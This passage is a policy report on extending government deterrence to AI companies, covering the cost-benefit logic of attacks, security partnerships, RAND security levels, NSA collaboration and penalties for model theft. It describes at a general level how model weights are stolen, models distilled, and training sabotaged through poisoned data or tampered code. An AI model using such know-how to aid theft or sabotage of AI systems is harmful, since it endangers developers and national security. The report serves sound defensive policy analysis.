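# Proposals to extend state deterrence to private AI companies

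## How companies and the state divide the work of cyber deterrence

Private companies build and hold the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies, known as AI developers or labs, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Their trained models are unusually easy to steal because a model consists of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Foreign governments have reason to want these weights, and may come to have reason to sabotage the projects that produce them. A company can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, but it can threaten almost nothing in response, because sanctions, criminal charges and military force are powers of the state.

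Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to protect AI companies with the threat of state punishment. Some want closer security partnerships between governments and developers, or penalties for anyone who steals or copies a model. Others want a government to declare that it will treat an attack on an AI company as an attack on the nation. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the most drastic of the schemes, states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

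Cybersecurity offers a precedent for the AI proposals because there, too, companies own most of the networks and foreign states are among the attackers. Over roughly two decades, the United States has come to rely on private owners to secure their networks and on the government to identify and punish foreign attackers. This arrangement has a mixed record as a deterrent, but it is the closest thing the AI proposals have to a tested model.

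### The basic terms

Deterring someone means making them expect that an act will do them more harm than good. The political scientist Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) starts from two classical forms of deterrence: denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, and punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation. Nuclear strategists thought mostly about punishment, since nobody had a good defense against nuclear weapons. Early writers on cyberattacks shifted the emphasis back to denial, since defenders often could not tell who had attacked them.

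Nye adds two broader influences, entanglement and norms. Because of entanglement, a Chinese attack on the American power grid would also hurt China, whose economy depends on trade with the United States. Violating a norm damages the violator's reputation even when nobody retaliates. Purists would not count either influence as deterrence, but both can dissuade an attacker.

Extended deterrence is a state's threat to punish attacks on someone other than itself, traditionally an ally. The persistent difficulty is making the threat credible. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether the United States would risk a nuclear attack on New York to defend Berlin. American troops in Berlin helped make the threat credible, because the Soviet Union could not seize the city without killing Americans. A government that offers to protect an AI company faces a milder version of this problem. The company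 may be on the government's own soil, but it would lose files and money in an attack, and an attacker may doubt that any president would take serious risks over those.

Declaratory policy is what a state says in advance about how it will respond to an attack. Early in the Second World War, for example, President Roosevelt declared that the United States would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies used them first, implicitly threatening to retaliate in kind if they did.

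Attribution means establishing, and publicly stating, who carried out an attack. Attackers hide by routing their traffic through servers in several countries, working through proxies and planting false clues. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but the Justice Department later traced the theft to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree, with three audiences. The victim's government wants high confidence before it acts, and it can draw on spies as well as network forensics. The attacker knows what it did but not how much that government can see. The public may want proof, but releasing it can reveal how the government got it.

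### When an attack is worthwhile

One condition can carry these ideas through all the proposals. An attack is worthwhile to the attacker when

pG − c − qL > 0

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain if it does, c the cost of the operation, q the chance that punishment follows and L the loss which that punishment inflicts.

With the invented figures G = 100, c = 10, L = 60, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the sum is 60 − 10 − 6 = 44, so the attack goes ahead. If better defenses cut p to 0.1, the sum falls to 10 − 10 − 6 = −6, and there is no attack. If the defenses stay the same but the state raises q to 0.9, the sum is 60 − 10 − 54 = −4, and again there is no attack.

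Punishment is the harder of the two routes. With these figures, it has to follow more than 83 percent of the time to deter on its own, and q is the product of two chances: that the state identifies the attacker, and that it then chooses to act. If each is 0.9, q is only 0.81, the sum is 1.4, and the attack still pays. Making the punishment harsher does little while it remains rare. At q = 0.1, L would have to exceed 500, five times the value of the prize. Moderate progress on both sides can be enough, since p = 0.3 with q = 0.4 also gives −4.

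Companies and governments control different terms of the condition. A company's defenses set p and much of c, while the state sets q and L. The gain, G, depends mainly on what the target is worth to the attacker. An owner who can recover quickly lowers G for an attacker who wants disruption, but not for a thief who wants a copy.

All five numbers are the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong. Nye stresses that deterrence is psychological and that the parts of a government rarely share one view. For example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk differently. A defense that nobody outside the company knows about, or a threat that nobody believes, does not change the attacker's calculation.

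### The six parts

No single law or strategy sets out how companies and the state divide the work of cyber deterrence. The list below is this report's own summary of American practice, and each item has exceptions.

1. The owner secures its systems, pays for the work and mostly chooses the level of security. Congress chartered the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to design a national cyber strategy, and in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) its chairmen observed that the private sector owns most critical infrastructure. They asked companies to strengthen their defenses and in the same breath disowned "onerous and counterproductive regulations." The weakness of leaving the choice to owners is that, as Nye points out, a firm's carelessness often costs the country more than it costs the firm. Some sectors do have binding rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in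 *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, examined seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, where overseers had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. AI developers, by contrast, had made only voluntary security commitments, and not all of them had done so.

2. Government help is mostly information and advice, which the owner may take or leave. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie (2026), expects the government's defensive help to consist of things like threat briefings and the seizure of internet domains that attackers use. He advises companies not to wait for it. For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues add access to government penetration testing (friendly hackers who probe a system for holes) and to personnel vetting. They rate this voluntary model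 lowest of their four options for the security it would achieve, and among the best for sparing industry any burden.

3. Only the state may strike back. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unauthorized access to a computer is a crime, and the law makes no general exception for a victim who breaks into the thief's machine. Companies can still do a good deal by lawful means. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding, in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), written for a Washington think tank, mention Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which dismantles attackers' infrastructure, and a newer disruption unit at Google. The government, for its part, does more than retaliate. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission endorsed "defend forward," a Pentagon concept in which American operators pursue and disrupt foreign hacking campaigns already under way.

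4. Companies often supply the evidence, and the state makes the accusation. Nye describes a growing private market in attribution. It is useful to governments because a security firm can publish its findings without exposing an intelligence source. A firm may name a culprit as well, but only a government can turn the name into an indictment or a sanctions listing.

5. The state judges each incident by its effects, and promises no particular response in advance. In international law an armed attack is a use of force grave enough to permit force in self-defense. By Nye's account, a cyber operation qualifies through its consequences, such as destruction of property, injury or death, whatever instrument the attacker used. In its 2011 cyber strategy the White House reserved the right to use "all necessary means," from diplomatic to military, and did not say which act would draw which response.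 Vagueness of this kind keeps an attacker from working safely right up to a known line. It also lets an optimistic attacker assume that q is low.

6. Spying draws charges and sanctions, not force. The last four administrations answered cyberattacks with sanctions and indictments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Intelligence services everywhere steal secrets, and Washington objected chiefly to theft for commercial advantage, which it said it did not practice itself.

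How well the last of these works is disputed, and the best evidence concerns China. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing intellectual property through computer networks. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, and the charges looked counterproductive. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration raised the possibility of sanctions. That September President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft for economic advantage.

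Nye concludes that the pressure changed what China said and perhaps what it did, while skeptics replied that some Chinese theft continued. Three years after his article, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission was more pessimistic. It found that attacks had continued despite the indictments and sanctions because attackers saw that they could damage the United States without significant retaliation, and that Chinese operators had stolen hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of intellectual property. The Commission therefore gave priority to denial, with punishment as one layer of a larger strategy. Charges against officers who will never enter an American courtroom impose only a small L, so the condition holds only if q is close to certainty or p is low.

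### What changed in 2026

The second Trump administration has tried to raise both q and L. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), published on March 6, declared that companies should not be left to face foreign militaries, spies and skilled criminals in cyberspace alone. It promised to use both offensive and defensive cyber operations and not to confine responses to cyberspace. The White House presented the document as a message to adversaries as well as to Congress, industry and allies, which makes it declaratory policy. An attacker can learn from it that there will be consequences, but not what would trigger them or how large they would be.

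The strategy changes the companies' role less. The administration wants fewer and simpler cybersecurity rules, and Hengesbaugh at Baker McKenzie takes this to mean that companies should expect no federal minimum standards. The White House also commits to securing the "data, infrastructure, and models" behind American leadership in AI, including data centers, but does not say who will do the work or who will pay for it.

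An early test came within days, on March 11, when a hacking group with Iranian backing attacked an American medical technology company. The United States and Israel had begun large-scale strikes on Iran less than two weeks before. On March 19 the Justice Department announced that it had seized four internet domains, citing the attack among its reasons. Hengesbaugh sees the episode as a concrete case of a foreign adversary launching a cyberattack on an American company as part of a military conflict. But the visible response was a modest law enforcement measure that earlier administrations also used. The United States may have responded covertly as well, but with the two countries already at war, it would be hard to distinguish a response to this attack from other wartime operations.

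The strategy pledged to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service took this to suggest that companies would engage attackers directly and independently, and listed open questions for Congress, including who would approve the targets and who would bear the liability. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of August 12 from President Trump, was more cautious. It ordered a program that lets vetted American companies break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups, but only on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure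 people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require a participating company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The state has therefore hired more people to do the work but still makes the decision. It is less clear how far the program reaches toward foreign governments. The memorandum excludes a group only if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction, and officials must assume that neither is true unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Shah and Harding at CSIS read the exclusion more broadly, as forbidding action against state-associated groups. Many groups have looser ties to a state. Russian criminals overlap heavily with Russian state hackers, and some Chinese hackers who work for the state commit crimes on the side. Shah and Harding warn that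 telling state hackers from criminals could take months, by which time the chance to act may have gone.

For an AI developer, the practical effect looks small. The program does not allow operations against a foreign intelligence service that steals a model. If a criminal gang with looser ties to a government stole it, the developer could share what it knew with a participating company, which could propose an operation. It is unclear whether many companies will participate. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at firms large enough to matter will accept undefined legal and operational risks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that in mid-October the government was still moving to staff the program's leadership and had not resolved how to pay or protect participating firms.

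### The attack on Sony Pictures

North Korea's 2014 attack on the American studio Sony Pictures illustrates this division of labor. Angry about a film it considered disrespectful of its leader, North Korea damaged the studio's machines, data and reputation. The studio was responsible for its own defenses (part 1), which failed, and it could not lawfully hack North Korea in return (part 3).

Washington made the accusation (part 4). According to Nye, the government tried to avoid explaining fully how it knew, and technical experts on the internet were openly skeptical at first. Their doubts faded after a press leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also compromised some of the secrecy of a sensitive source. Evidence from private companies can sometimes help the government avoid such exposure.

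President Obama had made no prior commitment about attacks on film studios. After the government blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures, he said that the United States would respond proportionally, at a time and in a manner of its own choosing (part 5). Nye places the attack below the threshold of armed attack. That is a judgment call, since the attack damaged computers, which are property, and it suggests how much discretion the effects test leaves to the government applying it. The United States responded publicly with new sanctions on North Korea in January 2015, and in 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer. Part 6 describes the same measures as responses to spying, although these attackers had gone well beyond spying.

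Difficulty with attribution, the usual explanation for weak cyber deterrence, does not fit this case very well. The United States identified the attacker and responded, so q turned out to be high. The problem was that L was low, because North Korea was already under sanctions and had little trade to lose. Nye notes that entanglement might not impose significant losses on such a state. Against a state like this, a company has to rely mostly on its own defenses.

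### Four hostile acts against AI developers

AI developers face four kinds of hostile act, and the arrangement that grew up around ordinary networks fits some of them better than others.

Theft of model weights is the most familiar threat. An intruder, a compromised supplier or an employee copies the file that contains the model. Under existing practice this is espionage, and the thief can expect charges and sanctions at worst. But the stakes may be much higher than in most commercial spying, because one copy can give the thief the product of an enormous training effort, and punishment cannot undo the transfer. That makes p especially important, and explains why RAND grades developers on a scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker they could withstand.

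Distillation is the training of one model on the answers of another. A rival sends a large number of questions to a developer's model and trains its own model on the replies, which gives it some of the original's abilities without access to the weights. The developer's usual defenses are of limited help because it sells answers to questions, and a distiller may look like one ordinary customer or thousands of them. A ban on unauthorized access is also hard to apply to a paying account holder.

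Saboteurs can make a project fail without copying anything, by corrupting the training data, tampering with the code or disabling the machines. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's uranium enrichment. Nye points out that it reached the centrifuges even though they weren't connected to the internet. Stuxnet plainly destroyed property, but a ruined training run could cost its owner a fortune without damaging any machines. It is unclear how a government that judges attacks by their effects would classify that.

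Physical attacks by missile, drone or explosive pose the opposite problem to cyberattacks. The damage is visible and the law on armed attack was written with such weapons in mind, but the division of labor makes owners responsible for defending their own sites, and no AI developer has air defenses. The 2026 strikes on commercial data centers in the Gulf have already made this a practical problem.

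## Government security partnerships with AI developers

In a security partnership, a government helps a company make attacks fail, which is a form of deterrence by denial. Government agencies might warn a developer about a hacking campaign, test its defenses, screen its staff or build it a safer data center. This help lowers p, the attacker's chance of success, and raises c, the cost of the operation. It has little effect on q, the chance of punishment, or L, its size.

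In a security partnership, the company keeps its models and its management, and in most versions it can decline the government's help. Under regulation, the government sets a standard, leaves the company to meet it and penalizes failure. Under nationalization, the government takes over the company or its models. These arrangements can overlap, since an agency that tests a company's defenses may insist on repairs, and one proposal would put private models into government-owned data centers.

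In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The agencies may offer threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly hackers attack AI systems, help vetting staff, research that companies cannot undertake alone, protection for data centers, and the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive. The memorandum sets no minimum level of security for partners, and the agencies can do only as much as Congress funds.

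*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes a larger change. It starts from the view that the security of the leading labs is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This contradicts part 1 of the cyber division of labor, under which the owner mostly chooses how secure to be.

### How secure developers are

RAND's scale of security levels comes from a 2024 report called *Securing AI Model Weights*.

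| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an evolving set of requirements for the highest security level, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. The attacker may spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access that its government has built up over decades. A developer at SL5 has to prevent such an attacker from copying, altering or disabling its models, so the level covers sabotage as well as theft.

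A company acting alone is unlikely to be able to defend its models against a top-priority state operation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that it is hard to protect a model while large numbers of untrusted users are sending it questions, and that even developing the option to do so could take years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found no existing facility that could make full use of the most capable models while defending them against such an operation. Nevo, who helped devise the RAND scale, doubts that anyone will build one without government support. The government has also kept some of the relevant anti-tamper technology to itself.

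The value of a stolen model explains why anyone would aim for such strong security. With the invented figures used earlier (G = 100, c = 10, q = 0.1 and L = 60), an attack is no longer worthwhile once p, its chance of success, falls below 0.16. If the model is worth ten times as much to the thief, p has to fall below 0.016. If the operation also costs five times as much, the threshold rises only to 0.056. A defense that fails one time in ten would therefore deter the thief only in the first case.

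Developers were well short of SL5 in 2025. According to IFP's plan, Google DeepMind intended to secure its models to SL2 once they could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) thought it very likely that Chinese intelligence services were already targeting American labs.

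The companies' security was not much better in 2026. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino judged that most leading companies remained vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If that is right about the criminals, most companies fall short of SL3 as well as SL5. Neither assessment rests on an independent audit, though. Nevo worked from the companies' public commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

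### Intelligence, vetting and testing

Intelligence sharing is the least controversial form of help. Agencies tell developers who is trying to break in and how, and developers report what they see on their own networks. CSET would build on existing channels such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal program that has already run AI exercises. Rosen and Covino want the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its industry partnerships to developers and data centers, with voluntary threat detection and analysis. Nevo would have intelligence agencies gather intelligence specifically on plans to steal, modify or sabotage AI systems, and would speed up security clearances so company staff could read it.

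In every proposed partnership, the best intelligence may be the hardest to share because it can reveal how the government got it. CSET argues that agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. That knowledge is useful, but much less so than a warning that a particular foreign unit has recruited a particular engineer.

Under IFP's plan, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency would develop a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems. The developer would limit what those people can do, for example by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model weights. Some of these measures may require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. A few employees who could undermine a system alone might eventually need protection themselves.

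Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test a company's security by attacking it much as a foreign service would. They would break into buildings, deceive employees and use zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker. They would also start some tests with an employee's credentials, to see how far a rogue insider could get. Commercial testers cannot reproduce all of this. But an agency that uses a zero-day in an exercise risks exposing a flaw it wanted for its own operations, so the agencies may hold back their best attacks. Nevo would also require companies to fix critical weaknesses quickly, which starts to turn the help into regulation.

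### Secure technology and facilities

The IFP plan would give the state a larger role in research. The NSA would develop and share better methods for auditing a company's code, which can run to billions of lines. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would work on ways to rewrite vulnerable software automatically and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Other agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware and trace the suppliers of AI components to find parts that come from hostile countries or a single source.

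The most expensive item is a new kind of data center. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites. It would then build small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones. These would be used for testing, and in an emergency they could protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale construction would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and public-private partnerships would operate them, as with the Energy Department's national laboratories. This arrangement has the advantage of being familiar, since CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes an existing federal push for the laboratories to work with AI companies.

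Rosen and Covino propose only a pilot to find out how feasible and expensive the advanced measures are. That seems a sensible place to begin, given how little anyone knows about the cost of running a popular model at SL5. The drawback is the delay, since Arnold points out that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while new models arrive much faster.

### A threat fusion center

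*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion center for AI, an office where several organizations pool what they know about a threat. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, starts from a June 2026 dispute over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a safeguarded version called Fable 5, then let the company restore them 18 days later. She blames the episode partly on the lack of any routine for sharing facts and thinks it left trust between the two sides low.

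Her center would pass classified and company-sensitive information between the government and companies, produce joint threat assessments, test models against classified knowledge and give companies a regular place to report suspicious behavior. Companies would share patterns of activity, high-risk prompts and evidence of foreign targeting, but no identifiable user logs or proprietary information. She expects few company employees to hold security clearances, because clearances are slow to obtain and only American citizens can get them. Other employees would receive one-time briefings or less sensitive versions of the reports.

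Hersman is mainly concerned with misuse, especially for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and less with theft. The center could still help against thieves, since a company may see how an intruder behaves while an intelligence agency knows who the intruder works for. Sharing this information would improve attribution and so raise q a little. However, Hersman wants firewalls that keep shared information out of punitive regulation and law enforcement, and companies will probably insist on something similar. A firewall that is too broad could keep useful evidence out of a criminal case against the thief.

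Rosen and Covino would instead make an existing office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the federal hub for information about AI risks, which would be quicker to set up than a new office. Hersman thinks existing structures lack the legal authority, secure computers and staff with security clearances for the job, and she regards the June memorandum's partnerships as ad hoc arrangements.

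### Binding standards

None of this obliges a company to act on what it learns. Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied how seven security regimes in other industries handle that problem, and also drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The regimes that worked had an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or the loss of benefits for companies that fell short. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common.

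The researchers then sketched four options for AI and rated each of them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Light |

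The first option would require an act of Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would sort high-risk developers into tiers, approve their security plans, inspect them and run its own penetration tests. It could fine a company or suspend its operations. The second option would apply only to developers that want federal business. They would have to pass an outside assessment and could lose their authorization later. Under the third, an industry consortium would list certified companies in a public registry and expel those that fail to maintain their standards.

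The June memorandum belongs in the bottom row of the table. It gives agencies a leading role but contains no security requirements that anyone could verify or enforce against a partner. Mitch and colleagues rate only the first option as a defense against states, the threat the partnerships are meant to address. The ratings are their own judgments, and no country has tried all four approaches on AI developers, so the table is better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size. In their view, the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

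### Antitrust protection

American developers could also warn one another when they spot an intruder's methods, which takes little effort and may stop the next attack. But competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law, and company lawyers tend to be cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses joint action against distillation as its main example. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that members had been careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

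Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on such partnerships in July 2026, with companion sponsors in the House. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes a gap in current law, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including theft or weaponization by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security, and certain weaknesses that would give an outsider unauthorized access. A company that cooperated to deal with one of these risks would have a defense in court if it could prove that it acted in good faith and solely for that purpose.

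The protection would extend to agreements to delay a model, and these are the most open to abuse. Developers that agree to hold back products are restricting output, which antitrust law normally treats as one of the worst offenses. The bill therefore requires them to notify the Justice Department first and lets the department ask a court to stop them. The article argues that these safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely. Its authors had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill, so they are not neutral.

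The precedent for clarifying antitrust law is encouraging. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Doubts persisted, partly because federal guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state courts, and Congress resolved them with a statute 20 months after the guidance. It is less certain that AI companies would cooperate freely once the law was clear, since proponents concede that rivalry also keeps them apart.

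### What the NSA is doing

On December 8, 2026, the NSA said publicly that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services. The agency said these services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It added that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," and that its help would let companies develop their technology at full speed.

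*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

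The NSA was also considering rules, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). These included security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in codes, and a first look for the agency at significant code-breaking results.

The NSA's denial that it was slowing technology in general does not rule out requests to pause or narrow cryptography research. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had made such requests. The published extracts from its statement also omit which companies are taking part, what help they receive and what they have agreed to in exchange. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had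 a key role in a voluntary program for testing models, but that in August its deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

So there is good evidence that a partnership exists, and very little about whether it has made anyone's weights harder to steal.

### The argument for state help

The case for partnerships depends on four claims: that a successful attack on an AI company would also harm the country, that companies spend too little on preventing one, that the state has abilities they lack, and that it can help without slowing them down.

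The first claim is strong for sabotage. IFP's plan points out that the armed forces, software developers and cyber defenders increasingly depend on AI, so a hidden flaw in a widely used model could do damage far outside the company that built it. The harm from theft depends on how far behind the thief is. Just Security cites testimony that the lead of American models over foreign ones has shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between four and six. A thief who would soon have built an equivalent model gains only a few months by stealing one.

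Those few months may matter more than they used to. Companies often keep their most capable models for internal use, as Rosen and Covino observe, so a thief who reaches those models may gain more than the public gap suggests. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. A model that can do such research could help the thief build its successors. The case for top-level protection is therefore much stronger for these models than for ones customers have used for six months.

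On the second claim, Nevo gives two reasons why companies underinvest. The first, which Nye also noted about cybersecurity in general, is that the company bears only part of the loss. In a hypothetical case, a security measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves it an expected $100 million, so the company would not buy it. If theft would also cost the rest of the country $9 billion, the measure's total expected benefit is $1 billion. Nevo gives the realistic example of a backdoor that a foreign government plants for use in wartime, which costs the company nothing in peacetime.

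The second reason is competition. A company with $4 billion at stake would pay $200 million for security work that saved it an expected $400 million, but not if the work also delayed a product and lost it $300 million in sales to a faster rival. The two problems call for different remedies. A subsidy or free government service reduces what the company pays, while a rule that binds every American developer removes much of the advantage of skimping on security. Voluntary partnerships reduce what the company pays but leave that advantage in place.

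This argument is persuasive, though nobody has shown how large the shortfall is. Companies have strong reasons of their own to protect models that cost so much to train, as Nevo accepts. The overseers in the RAND study thought the same of their own industries, but their belief is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. The best evidence is probably the companies' own modest commitments, so an up-to-date audit would be very useful.

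The third claim is right about intelligence on foreign services and about the tools of elite state hackers, which companies cannot buy. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models in this way. But government expertise has limits, and Hersman expects the two sides to have to share staff and costs, partly because government pay is so far below the industry's. Agencies are not always secure, either. In November 2026 Nextgov reported a hack of an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Rosen and Covino would make the latter office the hub for AI threat information, and a hub that collected several companies' weaknesses would be an attractive target.

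The fourth claim is the weakest. Nevo handles it by recommending "optionality," which means developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using them. Research on secure chips does not slow anyone's training run, but using the tools gets in the way of researchers by isolating networks and tightening limits on access. The cryptography episode involved a different kind of delay, in which officials reportedly asked companies to stop promising work, in part because they feared that China would steal it.

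That episode also suggests that strong security could help a company compete. If officials respond to weak security by holding back research or releases, a company that can protect its work may move faster. A lead is also worth little if a rival can copy it. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and hurt American firms against foreign ones, which is a fair concern about a rule that binds only Americans. The balance depends on the level of security, and the loss of speed at SL5 could be considerable.

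### Cost, small firms and secrecy

It is not settled who would pay for the added security. The IFP plan puts much of the cost on taxpayers, including the tens of billions for data centers, and the June memorandum leaves funding to future appropriations. One objection is that this would subsidize some of the world's best-funded companies. The counterargument is that the public would be buying protection against losses that fall mostly on the public. That justifies paying only for security that a company would not fund on its own, and an agency that negotiates badly will also pay for measures the company was about to buy anyway.

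Security partnerships could disadvantage small firms in two ways. Strict standards could keep them out of the market, because the fixed cost of compliance is a larger share of a small budget. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a firm's risk and capacity. Under their government-enforced option, a startup with a weak model would face no mandate. Government help could also reach only large firms, because startups are not members of the Frontier Model Forum and have less money for the legal reviews that cooperation currently requires. The Schiff-Banks bill would cover startups too, and an agency could open its threat briefings to them at little extra cost.

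The objection to secrecy is harder to answer. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes a framework, visible only to the participating companies, for dealings between the government and the labs. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the newsletter that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know." Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a list of a lab's weak points would help attackers. But CSET warns that too much could cause mistrust abroad. Voters also cannot judge a program if they can't see its terms.

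Secrecy also weakens deterrence, since defenses discourage only attackers who know about them. A government could publish each company's security level and who verified it without revealing the details. RAND's proposed registry of certified firms comes close to this. Foreign intelligence services can also learn from the NSA's statement that they now face the agency as well as the company, but this may not deter them without evidence of results.

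### Which parts of the division change

Partnerships mainly change parts 1 and 2. Owners still run their own systems, but the state takes on some of the work and expense, and under binding standards it also sets the minimum level of security. The state's help expands from information and advice to vetting, simulated attacks and perhaps buildings. Under the June memorandum, a company can still refuse all of this help.

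Part 4 changes a little if shared intelligence makes attribution faster. Parts 3, 5 and 6 do not change, so a foreign intelligence service that gets past the stronger defenses faces no heavier punishment than before.

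## Penalties for stealing or copying AI models

Penalties are meant to deter thieves who could get past a company's defenses despite its security partnerships, by raising q, the chance of punishment, or L, its size. The White House and Congress took first steps toward such penalties in 2026, but they have made accusations much more readily than they have imposed punishments.

### How theft differs from destruction

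The theft of an AI model is harder to notice than a fire that destroys a data center, because the company still has its model and everything works as before. The company may discover the theft months later, when a rival's product resembles its own, or it may never find out.

Late discovery weakens punishment. To punish sabotage, the state has to identify the attacker and then choose to act, but with theft someone must first notice that it happened. With the invented figures used earlier (G = 100, c = 10, p = 0.6) and a 0.9 chance that the state completes each of its two steps, a punishment of about 62 is enough to deter a saboteur whose attack is certain to be noticed. If a theft has only an even chance of being noticed, the punishment has to be about 123.

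The thief's gain is also permanent, because nobody can verify that a foreign lab has deleted every copy of the stolen model. Punishing the thief therefore does not restore the victim's lead, and its main value is discouraging future thefts.

Governments also have a reason to punish spying lightly, since a state that called every copied file an attack would condemn its own intelligence services. But most of the public AI cases involve theft for commercial advantage, because the accused are companies that sell models. The US government objects to this kind of theft most.

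### Weights, insiders and answers

Hackers who steal model weights get the whole model at once. If they work for a foreign intelligence service, criminal charges and sanctions have little effect on them.

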